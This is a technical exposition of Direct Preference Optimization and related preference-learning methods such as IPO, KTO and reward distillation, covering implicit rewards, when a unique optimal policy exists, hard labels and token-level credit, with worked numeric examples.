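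DPO's substitution can therefore represent every pattern of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward could produce, as long as the policy can take any distribution over responses. When the policy has a limited number of parameters, more rewards share the same best policy, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes these larger classes of rewards as the null space of a matrix. Suppose a network can't distinguish B from C and always keeps their probabilities in the reference's ratio of 3 to 2. Raising B's reward by 2 and lowering C's by 3 doesn't change their average reward, weighted by that ratio, so the network's best policy stays the same.

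The correspondence also runs from policies to rewards, since a policy with positive probabilities is optimal for its own implicit reward plus any C(x). *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that the implicit reward changes with every training step, so DPO does not maximise one fixed reward during training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) state as a lemma that the policy determines the reward up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. They use this lemma to extend their results about biased reward models to methods that have no separate reward model.

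However, being optimal for its own implicit reward does not make a policy good. The untrained reference is optimal for a reward of zero everywhere, and a policy that favours gibberish is optimal for a reward that favours gibberish. The implicit reward is informative about the labellers only to the extent that it predicts their choices.

### What β and the reference contribute

The optimal policy depends on r and β only through r/β, so, as Lamparth and colleagues note, multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Someone who knows the policy and the reference policy but not β can therefore recover the ratios between reward gaps, but not the size of the gaps or how often labellers would prefer the higher-reward response.

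Labeller noise makes it harder still to tell which reward a policy stands for. Suppose labellers prefer y to y′ with probability σ((r(x, y) − r(x, y′))/τ), where a larger τ means noisier choices. The comparisons identify only r/τ, and DPO then produces a policy proportional to π_ref exp(r/(τβ)). In the example, careful labellers (τ = 1) with β = 2 and noisy labellers (τ = 2) with β = 1 both lead to the policy (0.378, 0.320, 0.302). In terms of the original reward r, DPO maximises expected reward minus τβ times the KL divergence, so noisier labelling keeps the policy closer to the reference, just as a larger β would. A developer knows β and can correct for it, but no number of ordinary comparisons can separate weak preferences from noisy labelling, because both bring the choices closer to an even split.

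Changing the assumed reference has a larger effect, since it can change how the reward ranks the responses. The table shows several rewards that the policy (0.263, 0.316, 0.421) could stand for.

| Assumed reference for A, B, C | Assumed β | B beats A | C beats B | C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (the true one) | 1 (the true one) | 66.7% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.1 | 51.7% | 51.7% | 53.5% |
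| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 94.1% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 54.5% | 57.1% | 61.5% |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 44.4% | 44.4% | 39.0% |

With a uniform reference, the implied reward depends only on the policy's probabilities. B is 1.2 times as probable as A, so the implied chance that B beats A is 1.2/2.2, or 0.545, but the labellers actually prefer B 2/3 of the time. With the reference in the last row, A becomes the best response because the policy gives A more probability than that reference does.

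Any policy π is optimal for any reward r if the reference model is proportional to π(y|x) exp(−r(x, y)/β). A trained model without its reference is therefore no evidence about what its labellers wanted.

Developers who train in rounds can easily use the wrong reference. Suppose a developer runs DPO twice on the example's preferences with β = 1, using the first round's policy as the reference for the second. The final policy gives the right reward gaps when compared with the first-round policy. If the developer compares it with the original model instead, the log-ratios from the two rounds add together, so the gaps are twice as large and imply that B beats A 80% of the time.

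### Comparing rewards across prompts

An implicit reward equals the labellers' reward minus β log Z(x), which varies between prompts. Rafailov and colleagues describe this term as the soft value of the reference. It is a kind of average of the rewards the reference's own responses would earn, with extra weight on the high ones. In the example it is 0.64, compared with a plain average of 0.49. The implicit reward therefore measures how a response compares with what the reference would typically have written for the same prompt.

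Suppose rewards did measure quality on a common scale, and a second prompt had three excellent responses, each with a reward of 5. The reference would already be optimal for that prompt, so all three implicit rewards would be 0. Response C to the first prompt has a reward of only 1.39 but an implicit reward of 0.74, so ranking all the responses by implicit reward would put C above the three excellent ones.

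An explicit reward model trained on the same comparisons has the same problem. Its training loss doesn't change if the rewards for all responses to a prompt shift by the same amount, so the levels it assigns to different prompts depend on the network's architecture and training. The data could fix these levels only if labellers compared a response to one prompt with a response to another. Skalse and colleagues analyse a setting in which people compare complete sequences of actions from different starting points, where the rewards can shift only by one constant shared by all starting points. Ordinary preference data for language models contain no comparisons between prompts.

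Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that generating text doesn't require comparing rewards across prompts, since a model only chooses between responses to the same prompt. They trained models on solutions to mathematics problems that a judge model had scored between 0 and 1. Their theory predicts that the implicit reward equals the score plus a constant for each problem, and they report a linear fit with R² = 0.97. This supports a linear relationship, but it doesn't test the predicted slope of one, because R² would be the same for any non-zero slope.

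The average implicit reward of a policy's own responses is an especially poor measure of quality. By the definition of the KL divergence,

E[β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π

In the example, the average over the policy's own responses is 0.263 × (−0.642) + 0.316 × 0.051 + 0.421 × 0.744 = 0.161. This average can never be negative, and it grows as training moves the policy away from the reference, regardless of how good the labellers' judgements were. If they had ranked the three responses in the opposite order, with the same gaps, the average would still have been positive, at 0.109. The average over responses drawn from the reference is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which can never be positive and is −0.157 in the example. A chart of average implicit reward during training therefore depends heavily on which model wrote the responses.

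*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the first of these averages as a baseline. The method trains on single responses marked as desirable or undesirable, so it has no paired response to compare each one with. Instead, it counts a response as a gain or a loss relative to the policy's average log-ratio, which is its KL divergence from the reference. The idea comes from prospect theory, a psychological account in which people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains.

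Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that rewards with the same preferences and optimal policy can differ in the value people get from the responses. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt can turn what a person would experience as a loss into a gain. A developer who cares about how satisfied users are, as well as which response they prefer, therefore needs information that comparisons don't provide.

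The shift can also mislead a search for biases in a reward. Lamparth and colleagues measure how strongly a reward depends on features such as length by fitting a linear model to many responses. A reward might ignore length but be one point higher for every response to an essay prompt than for every response to a factual question. Because essays are longer, the linear fit would find a reward for length, although length never affects which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher. They also give a centred version of their measure that does not change when the rewards for each prompt are shifted.

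### Rewards for individual tokens

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and so is the implicit reward. Each token a, chosen after the text s, contributes β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). The labellers judged only whole responses, so we can't assume this number is their reward for that token.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out what the number means. Let r(s, a) be a reward for each token, and let V*(s) be the most that any policy can still obtain from the partial text s, counting future rewards and subtracting future KL penalties. V* is zero once the response is finished. The optimal policy then satisfies

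β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

where s′ is the text after adding a. The right-hand side is the optimal advantage of the token: its immediate reward plus the change in prospects that it brings about. When these terms are added up over a response, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels. What remains is the total reward minus V*(x). At the level of whole responses, V*(x) is the familiar β log Z(x).

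In the example, A is the single token a, while B and C both begin with the token k, followed by b in B and c in C. The last two columns show two ways of distributing the labellers' rewards over the tokens.

| Token | Reference probability | Policy probability | Log-ratio | Reward, if paid at the end | Reward, if partly paid early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.263 | −0.642 | 0 | 0 |
| k | 0.5 | 0.737 | 0.388 | 0 | 0.693 |
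| b, after k | 0.6 | 0.429 | −0.336 | 0.693 | 0 |
| c, after k | 0.4 | 0.571 | 0.357 | 1.386 | 0.693 |

If all the reward comes at the end, k has no reward of its own, but it raises the value from log 1.9 to log 2.8, so its log-ratio is 0.388. The token b has a negative log-ratio, even though the response it completes is better than A, because c would have completed an even better one. A negative log-ratio therefore means that a token was a worse choice than usual at that point, which doesn't make it undesirable in itself.

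Both distributions of the reward lead to the same policy and the same log-ratios. They differ by what reinforcement-learning researchers call potential-based shaping:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ assigns a number to every partial text and zero to finished ones. Here Φ is 0.693 for the text k and zero otherwise. Over a complete response the potentials cancel, as the values did, except for −Φ(x), which depends only on the prompt. Conversely, any two ways of dividing the same total reward among the tokens differ by some potential, because each partial text can arise only by adding its tokens in order. *RED* (2024) spreads a response's reward over its tokens and relies on this freedom to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

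Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues extend Theorem 1 to this setting by showing that every class of token rewards related by shaping contains a member of the form β log(π/π_ref). Their description of DPO as able to learn any token-level reward is true of the class and the resulting policy, but not of the original token rewards. The policy doesn't identify those rewards because it determines only the advantage of each token, and the advantages are compatible with any shaping potential.

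They also looked at the token scores of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that they had trained with DPO to summarise forum posts. One post was about a job offer of $38,000. When they changed the salary in a correct summary to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position, the scores for the wrong salary and job title stood out, while the other tokens kept similar scores. Nobody had labelled individual tokens, so the model must have learned from judgments of whole summaries to score such errors differently. The evidence is a handful of examples, with no count of how often errors stand out this way.

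The same equation implies that, for the optimal policy, β times the log-probability of a partial text equals the reward so far, plus the value of what can follow, plus β times the reference's log-probability, minus a constant. Searching for probable text should therefore also find text likely to earn a high reward, adjusted for how likely the reference was to write it. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. With five beams, GPT-4 chose the model's summaries over the dataset's preferred ones 10–15% more often than without the search. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and their win rate fell. They interpret the decline as over-optimisation of an imperfect reward. A model trained with PPO also got worse when they used more than two beams.

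### Judging unfinished text

The potentials cancel only because both responses start from the same prompt and are finished. If labellers compare fragments, the potential at the end of each fragment remains. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that methods which maximise reward per token or per step must therefore specify or estimate this potential. With limited data, a large potential keeps the policy close to familiar responses, while a small one can encourage unfamiliar ones.

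Skalse and colleagues prove that comparing fragments would reveal the true token rewards if labellers compared every possible fragment, including single steps and empty fragments, and judged each by the reward collected so far. In the example, a labeller would compare the fragment k with the empty fragment. The labeller would prefer k two times out of three if k itself earns a reward of 0.693, but only half the time if all the reward comes at the end.

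However, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that people judge fragments by regret, meaning how far a fragment falls short of the best available decisions. They give the example of two fragments that each take two steps through a grid, one towards the goal and the other away from it, where every step has a reward of −1. A labeller who adds up rewards is indifferent between them, whereas most people would choose the first. Negative regret is a sum of advantages, so a model fitted to choices based on regret learns advantages even if its developers call them rewards.

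If labellers judged k by its log-ratio of 0.388, they would prefer it to the empty fragment about 60% of the time under both distributions of the reward, so the developer couldn't use the comparison to tell which distribution was right. More detailed labels can therefore determine the token rewards only if the developer knows how people judge unfinished text. The developer doesn't need to know this for complete responses to a single prompt, because Knox and colleagues show that the two theories predict the same choices when both paths start at the same point and reach an end, and each action has only one possible outcome.

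A perfectly estimated advantage would be harmless as a reward in their setting. They measure advantage against a policy that always acts optimally, with no KL penalty, so the best action in every state scores zero and the others score less. Maximising the total then leads to the same actions as choosing the highest advantage at each step, but takes more computation. An imperfect estimate is riskier. If all the fragments in the data have the same length, adding a constant to every step changes no prediction, so the data can't determine the constant. But when the agent itself decides when to stop, a positive constant rewards it for continuing and a negative one for stopping early.

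Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in small grid worlds with artificial preferences. In 75 of them, treating the learned advantage as a reward performed differently from choosing the action with the highest advantage. They predicted which method would do better from whether the agent could collect a positive total reward by repeating a loop, and the prediction was correct in 73 of the 75.

A language model can't return to an earlier text, but it can collect more of a per-token bonus by continuing to write. A bonus of 0.01 per token adds 5 points to a 500-token response and 1 point to a 100-token response, so it can change which response is best. Comparing whole responses can reveal such a bonus if their lengths differ. Comparing fragments of equal length can't, so a developer who adds up token scores from those fragments over whole responses may include the bonus without knowing it.

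The distinction between reward and advantage also affects how to interpret chatbot training. Developers have usually trained the model to maximise the learned score of its next reply, ignoring later turns. If the score is a reward for that reply alone, this is short-sighted, because a clarifying question may score low now but lead to a much better answer later. Knox and colleagues observe that if labellers already consider where a reply is likely to lead, the score is an advantage, and choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn is correct.

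## When does the objective have exactly one best policy?

The reference policy, β and all the preference probabilities together determine the one policy that corresponds to the labellers' rewards. But labellers never compare every pair of responses, so a developer has to minimise the DPO loss on only the compared pairs. That loss can have one best policy, infinitely many, or none. We assume for now that the policy can be any distribution over responses, that labellers follow Bradley–Terry exactly, and that the data are unlimited.

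### The comparison graph

Take one prompt and write s(y) for the implicit reward β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). For each pair of responses y and y′, let w be the share of comparisons that involve the pair and p the probability that y wins. The population loss is a sum over pairs:

L = Σ w [−p log σ(s(y) − s(y′)) − (1 − p) log σ(s(y′) − s(y))]

Each pair's term in the loss depends only on the gap s(y) − s(y′), and is smallest when σ(s(y) − s(y′)) = p. Under Bradley–Terry, setting s to the labellers' rewards minimises every term at once. A policy therefore minimises the loss exactly when, for every pair that occurs, its implicit rewards differ by the same amount as the labellers' rewards.

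The loss is also convex in the implicit rewards, which rules out separate valleys. To check this, add t·v(y) to each implicit reward and take the second derivative with respect to t:

Σ w σ(s(y) − s(y′)) σ(s(y′) − s(y)) (v(y) − v(y′))²

No term can be negative, so the loss never curves downwards. The sum is zero only if v has the same value for both responses in every pair that labellers compare. (The loss is not convex in the probabilities themselves, nor in a network's parameters, so real training has no such protection.)

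The comparison graph has a point for each response and a line between any two that labellers compare. Two responses belong to the same connected part if a chain of comparisons links them. The loss determines the gap in implicit reward between any two responses in the same part, because gaps add up along the chain. It doesn't determine the gaps between parts, because raising all the implicit rewards in one part by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. A graph with k parts allows k such shifts, but the requirement that probabilities add up to one removes one of them, so k − 1 quantities stay free. The comparisons therefore determine how each part divides its probability among its own responses, but not how much probability each part receives.

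The graph can be connected without containing every pair. If labellers compare A with B and B with C, they reveal two gaps of log 2, so the gap between A and C must be their sum, log 4. The best policy is again (0.263, 0.316, 0.421), although nobody compared A with C. Connecting n responses takes at least n − 1 compared pairs.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, give a version of this result for a common way of collecting data, where a developer draws both responses in a pair independently from a distribution μ over a finite set of responses. If μ gives each response a positive probability, every pair is sometimes drawn, so the graph has a single part. By their Proposition 27, the DPO loss then has exactly one minimising policy. The proposition doesn't assume Bradley–Terry. At the minimum, each response's predicted win rate against opponents drawn from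 μ equals its actual win rate against them.

The proof uses the second derivative above to show that there is at most one minimiser. Showing that one exists requires a further assumption, because the paper's definition of preferences allows probabilities of 0 and 1. If C always beat A and B, the loss would keep falling as C's implicit reward rose, and no policy with positive probabilities would minimise it. Bradley–Terry with finite rewards excludes this case because it keeps every preference probability strictly between 0 and 1.

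Under Bradley–Terry, the best policy is the same for every μ that covers all the responses, as Chen, He and colleagues also prove. But μ affects how much the loss rises when the policy moves away from the best one. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 comparisons are between A and B, and the remaining one is between B and C. The best policy is still unique, but raising C's implicit reward by 1 relative to the others would raise C's probability from 42% to 66% and the loss only from 0.6365 to 0.6366. With any realistic amount of data, sampling noise would hide a difference that small.

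### When labellers compare only A and B

If we remove the comparisons that involve C, the graph has two parts, one with A and B and one with C alone, so one quantity is free. B beats A two times in three, so B's implicit reward exceeds A's by log 2. At β = 1, π(B) = (0.3/0.5) × 2 × π(A) = 1.2 π(A). Every policy with that ratio has the lowest possible loss. The table shows three of them, with the untrained reference for comparison.

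| Policy (A, B, C) | DPO loss | Implied chance that C beats B | Expected reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.263, 0.316, 0.421 | 0.637 | 66.7% | 0.64 |
| 0.05, 0.06, 0.89 | 0.637 | 95.7% | 0.16 |
| 0.45, 0.54, 0.01 | 0.637 | 2.7% | 0.15 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (reference) | 0.693 | 50% | 0.49 |

The last column shows each policy's score on the KL-regularised objective, calculated with the labellers' true rewards. Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from this objective, but two of the three policies that minimise the loss score lower on it than the model did before DPO training.

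*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) describes this freedom as a multiplier. Multiplying the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same number M leaves their ratio unchanged, so the loss doesn't change either. Starting from the first row of the table, M can be any positive number below about 1.73, where the probability of C would reach zero.

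Jiang and colleagues conclude that the KL regularisation fails when there are too few constraints. The penalty in the original objective depends on the probability of every response, including C. In the DPO loss, the penalty remains only through β's effect on the ratios between compared responses. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the best ratio of B to A from 1.2 to about 614, but C's probability can still be anything between 0 and 1.

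The preference data also leave C's reward undetermined when they are used to train an explicit reward model. Suppose the model scores A at 0 and B at log 2. If it scores C at log 4, the best policy for the second stage of RLHF is the one in the first row of the table. A score of 3.80 gives the second row, and −2.89 gives the third. Once C has a score, the KL-regularised objective has exactly one best policy, so the ambiguity in RLHF is in the reward. In both RLHF and DPO, the network's architecture and training determine C's final probability.

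### One missing response is enough

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* that the best policy is not unique if even one response is missing from the data. Given any policy that minimises the loss, we can multiply the probability of every other response by the same factor, between zero and one, and give the freed probability to the missing response. The loss doesn't change because the ratios among the sampled responses stay the same. In the first row of the table, halving the probabilities of A and B raises C from 0.421 to 0.711. Each factor gives a different policy, so if there is one minimiser, there are infinitely many.

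This matters because a response can be any string of tokens of any length, so there are infinitely many possible responses, and a dataset contains only finitely many. Suppose, for simplicity, that a prompt has n possible responses and labellers compare one pair. The graph then has n − 1 parts: the pair, and n − 2 responses on their own. It takes n − 1 numbers to describe a policy over n responses, and the comparison fixes one of them. Each prompt also has its own graph, and Hong and colleagues point out that the pairs would have to satisfy the conditions for uniqueness for each of infinitely many prompts.

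They add that even infinite data would not help, and say this refutes a popular claim that DPO works better given enough data. Infinite data would indeed not help if the sampler can never produce the missing response. For example, many samplers discard the least likely tokens at each step, and a fixed collection of responses excludes everything outside it. But a language model that samples from its full distribution gives every response some probability, so unlimited data from it would eventually include them all. The comparison graph would then be connected. Under Bradley–Terry, the best policy would be unique even with infinitely many responses, because the argument about gaps applies to each pair separately. Still, any dataset a developer could collect would leave out almost every possible response, whatever the sampler.

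More data of the same kind still makes the estimated gaps between responses in the data more accurate, so a weaker version of the practical claim still holds.

### Ford's condition for a finite best fit

With finite data, recorded frequencies replace the true preference probabilities, and it starts to matter which response won each comparison. Ford's 1957 result shows that the likelihood has a finite maximiser if and only if, for every division of the responses into two non-empty groups, some response in the first group has beaten some response in the second. This maximiser is unique up to adding the same constant to every reward.

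Ford's condition applies to the comparison graph with each line replaced by arrows from losers to winners. It requires a path along the arrows from every response to every other. A connected graph can fail this condition. For example, if one response is compared with all the others and always wins, no arrow leads away from it.

Labellers who follow Bradley–Terry exactly will often produce data that fail Ford's condition. Suppose one labeller judges each of the three pairs in the example once. The data satisfy the condition only if the winners form a cycle, such as B over A, C over B and A over C. The two possible cycles have a combined probability of 8/45, so 82% of such datasets have no finite best fit. With five judgements of each pair, only 8% have none. With a cycle, the best fit gives all three responses equal rewards, as before, so the policy stays at the reference.

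Hong and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by the statisticians Bong and Rinaldo for the weakest known conditions on the choice of pairs that ensure a unique best fit, but they knew of no work that applied such conditions to DPO.

### Hard labels

Preference datasets for language models usually contain one judgement per pair, recorded as a hard label, and the loss treats the chosen response as if it would win every time. Even if labellers prefer C to A only 80% of the time, one judgement gives a recorded frequency of either 0 or 1. With three labellers, all three would still choose C 51% of the time, again giving a recorded frequency of 1.

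Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO has the same problem as explicit rewards. If C won every recorded comparison with A, the margin m between their implicit rewards has no finite optimum. An infinite margin requires π(A) = 0, whatever the value of β.

The formula for the trained ratio raises the labellers' odds to the power 1/β, so β limits how far the policy moves only if the labellers are not unanimous. With β = 10, a very strong penalty, and a reference ratio of B to A of 0.6, the trained ratio is 0.64 if B wins two thirds of the time. It is 0.95 if B wins 99% of the time and 1.51 at 99.99%, so even near-unanimous labellers move the policy only moderately. At exactly 100%, the odds are infinite, which makes the trained ratio infinite for any finite β.

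Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this with a policy that had three parameters, one for each of three responses. Three comparisons in the dataset ranked the responses in a strict order. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated each run ten times. DPO put all the probability on the top response at every regularisation strength they tried.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, examine what happens when margins are unlimited and some responses are missing from the data. They consider hard-labelled pairs in which no response appears twice, and a policy with a separate parameter for each response. Such a policy minimises the DPO loss if the probability of every losing response goes to zero while every winner keeps some positive probability, however small. In the example, suppose the only record is that C beat A. A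 policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.99 and 0.01 has zero loss, although it almost never produces the winner and almost always produces B, which no labeller looked at.

Separate parameters are an idealisation, since a language model computes all its probabilities with shared ones. But Fisch and colleagues argue that the assumption is more realistic than it looks, because policies have billions of parameters and most prompts have one or a few labels. They also examine a bag-of-words model, which shares parameters and draws each token independently from a single distribution.

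Suppose a model's vocabulary has four equally likely words, "the", "cat", "sat" and "dog", and the winner is "the cat sat" and the loser is "the dog sat". Because only one word differs, each DPO update makes "cat" more likely and "dog" less likely, but doesn't change the relative probability of "the" and "sat". When the winner has become 403 times as probable as the loser, its probability has fallen from 1.6% to 0.2%, and "cat cat cat" has a probability of 75%. Fisch and colleagues prove that in this model probability moves towards strings made only of the tokens that most distinguish the winner from the loser. Researchers have also observed the probability of preferred responses falling in real language models.

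These results describe where training would end up if it continued forever. To predict a preference with 99% confidence, the policy needs a margin m of 4.6 between the implicit rewards. At that point the weight σ(−m) on the pair's gradient is only 1%, so the margin grows slowly. Reaching it takes a change of 4.6 in the log of the probability ratio at β = 1, but a change of 46 at β = 0.1. β therefore still matters when training stops early, and Fisch and colleagues accept that it can limit how fast the policy drifts, though not where it ends up.

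An explicit reward model trained on the same hard labels has no finite best fit either. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF handles such labels better in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits them. Its scores stay finite, so the KL penalty in the second stage can keep the policy close to the reference model. In DPO, the reward model and the policy are the same network, so there is no separate underfitted reward to limit how far the policy moves. This explanation depends on developers regularising the reward model, which the RLHF objective itself does not require.

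### Three ways to keep the margin finite

Under Bradley–Terry, RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the average log-odds of beating a sampled opponent, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 50% to 60% adds as much as raising it from 99% to 99.33%, and a certain win has infinite log-odds, which outweigh any penalty. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), proposed by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, replaces the log-odds with the win probability itself, which can never exceed 1.

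The resulting loss is a square. Let h be the change, relative to the reference, in the log of the winner's probability divided by the loser's. The IPO loss on a triple is

(h − 1/(2β))²

Training moves h towards the target 1/(2β), and back if it overshoots. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) identify this as the property that DPO's loss lacks on finite data. When the labels on a single pair disagree, the targets partly cancel, and the implicit-reward gap βh settles at p − ½. Under DPO it would settle at log(p/(1 − p)).

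For the three hard labels that rank C above B above A, the best policy under IPO is (0.382, 0.320, 0.298) at β = 1 and (0.488, 0.303, 0.209) at β = 10, which is very close to the reference. In the experiment with three parameters, IPO also stayed close to the reference when the regularisation was strong.

When Bradley–Terry is right and the data are plentiful, IPO's finite margin can keep it from reaching the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty. If all three pairs in the example come up equally often, with the true preference probabilities, IPO's best policy at β = 1 is (0.445, 0.312, 0.243), while the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty is (0.263, 0.316, 0.421). Lowering IPO's β to 0.22 would give the second policy because the example is symmetrical enough, but with uneven reward gaps usually no value of β would. IPO's best policy also depends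 on which responses are compared, since it scores each response by its average win rate. Chen, He and colleagues prove that under Bradley–Terry the implicit rewards still rank the responses correctly for any sampling distribution that covers them all.

A smaller change is to soften the labels. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that each label is wrong with some small probability ε. The loss on a triple becomes

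−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

This is lowest at m = log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.20 when ε is 0.1. Softening in effect adds a small fraction of a defeat to every recorded win, so every line in the comparison graph has arrows in both directions. Ford's condition then holds for any connected graph. But softening also shrinks gaps that were already estimated correctly. If B beats A in two thirds of many comparisons, a softening of 0.1 reduces the fitted gap from 0.69 to 0.55.

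Fisch and colleagues take the target from an explicit reward model instead. They first train the reward model on the comparisons, then train the policy so that the gaps between its implicit rewards match the gaps between the explicit ones:

(r(y) − r(y′) − (s(y) − s(y′)))²

This is called reward distillation. The reward model outputs finite numbers, so the margins are finite, and the developer can regularise the reward model separately. If the pairs cover all possible responses, the minimiser is the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective for that reward. The proof does not use the Bradley–Terry model.

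The experiment compared distillation with DPO and IPO on summaries of forum posts, using training sets in which the longer summary was preferred in 20% to 80% of pairs. Distillation, particularly with an added penalty for departing from the reference, did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased data and better on biased data. The experiment measures robustness to a misleading feature of the labels, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from finite margins.

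The next table compares the methods on a single hard label, in which C beat A. The distillation row assumes that the reward model gives the true gap of log 4, which cannot be determined from one label.

| Method | Change in log(π(C)/π(A)) at β = 1 | The same at β = 0.1 | π(C)/π(A) at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| DPO with labels softened by 0.1 | 2.20 | 22.0 | 3.6 |
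| IPO | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.66 |
| Reward distillation | 1.39 | 13.9 | 1.6 |

At β = 0.1, a change of 22 multiplies the ratio of C to A by about 3.5 billion. Softened labels therefore give a finite margin, but at the small values of β that developers often use, it is hard to tell from an infinite one. At the same β, IPO multiplies the ratio by about 148.

None of the four rows determines the probability of B. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum when the sampled responses include everything the reference can produce. In an appendix, they drop this assumption for a case with three responses, one of which is never sampled, and find infinitely many optimal policies. When labellers compare only A and B in the running example, IPO at β = 1 sets the ratio of B's probability to A's at 0.71, and C can again have any share of the total.

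Reward distillation can connect the graph because it doesn't need preference labels for new pairs. A developer can sample pairs that include the missing response and have the reward model score them. The best policy is then unique, but the probability it gives that response depends on a score the reward model extrapolated from other comparisons.

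## What happens in practice to responses that nobody compared?

When labellers compare only A and B, the DPO loss is equally low for every policy that makes B 1.2 times as probable as A, whatever probability it gives C. The policy a training run ends with depends on where training starts, how the network shares its parameters between responses, and when the developer stops.

### How training settles on one policy

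A network gives each option a raw score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Suppose each of the three responses has its own logit. The log of the ratio of B's probability to A's is then B's logit minus A's, so C's logit doesn't appear in the loss and gradient descent never changes it. Each step raises B's logit and lowers A's by the same amount.

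Starting from the reference (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with β = 1 and the true preference probabilities, training in small steps leads to the policy (0.362, 0.434, 0.205). C's probability rises only from 0.2 to 0.205, and it changes at all only because the probabilities must add up to one. Under the labellers' rewards, it should be 0.421.

A language model builds responses out of tokens, so making one response more likely can make others more likely too. If B and C begin with the same token, increasing that token's probability to favour B also makes C more likely. If C shares its first token with A instead, C's probability falls along with A's. The table shows the result of gradient descent in each case, with a separate logit for every token in every context.

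| Structure of the responses | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared | 0.362 | 0.434 | 0.205 |
| B and C share a first token | 0.352 | 0.423 | 0.225 |
| A and C share a first token | 0.372 | 0.447 | 0.181 |

All three policies have the lowest possible loss. They differ only because of a detail of how the responses are written.

In a real network almost every parameter affects almost every response. Write g(y) for the gradient of log π(y|x) with respect to the parameters, and η for the learning rate. One small step on a pair changes the log-probability of any response y, compared or not, by approximately

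ηβσ(−m) g(y) · (g(y_w) − g(y_l))

The dot product is positive if the parameter changes that favour the winner over the loser also favour y. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove that a step leaves uncompared responses unchanged, under the simplifying assumption that each response has its own parameters. When they took one step on a single pair with a real model, unrelated responses stayed almost as likely as before, but a response similar in meaning to the winner became noticeably more likely.

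The stopping point matters most with hard labels. Suppose the only record is that B beat A, and each response has its own logit. C's probability falls from 0.167 when the margin m is 2 to 0.062 when m is 4.6, and would approach zero if training continued forever.

In practice the training signal fades long before that, because the weight σ(−m) shrinks as the margin m grows, whatever the absolute probabilities are. With β = 0.1 and a reference that gives both responses a log-probability of −100, a policy that gives the winner −90 and the loser −136 has a margin of 4.6 and a weight of 1%. A policy that gives them −150 and −196 has the same margin and weight, although the winner is now e^50 times less likely than at the start.

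Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. They note that supervised fine-tuning has already made both responses far more likely than meaningless text, so both likelihoods can fall a long way. Once the margin is large, the pair's gradient is almost zero and does little to raise the preferred response's likelihood again.

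Because the margin is measured relative to the reference, the training signal can also fade too early. If the reference favours the loser by 20 in log-probability and training cuts this gap to 1, then at β = 0.1 the pair's gradient weight drops from 50% to 13%, although the policy still gives the loser a higher probability. Yuan, Yu and colleagues call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*.

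The signal fades more in some models than in others. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) tracked the average of βσ(−m) on held-out pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences about dialogue. Over the first 4,500 training examples, the average fell by 43.5% for Pythia-410M and by 3.7% for LLaMA-7B.

### When preferred responses become less likely

In *Smaug* (2024), Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues pointed out that DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response even as its probability relative to the rejected response rises. They suspected that this was caused by pairs with a small edit distance, such as two worked sums that differ in one digit, and proposed a penalty for when the preferred response falls below its starting probability.

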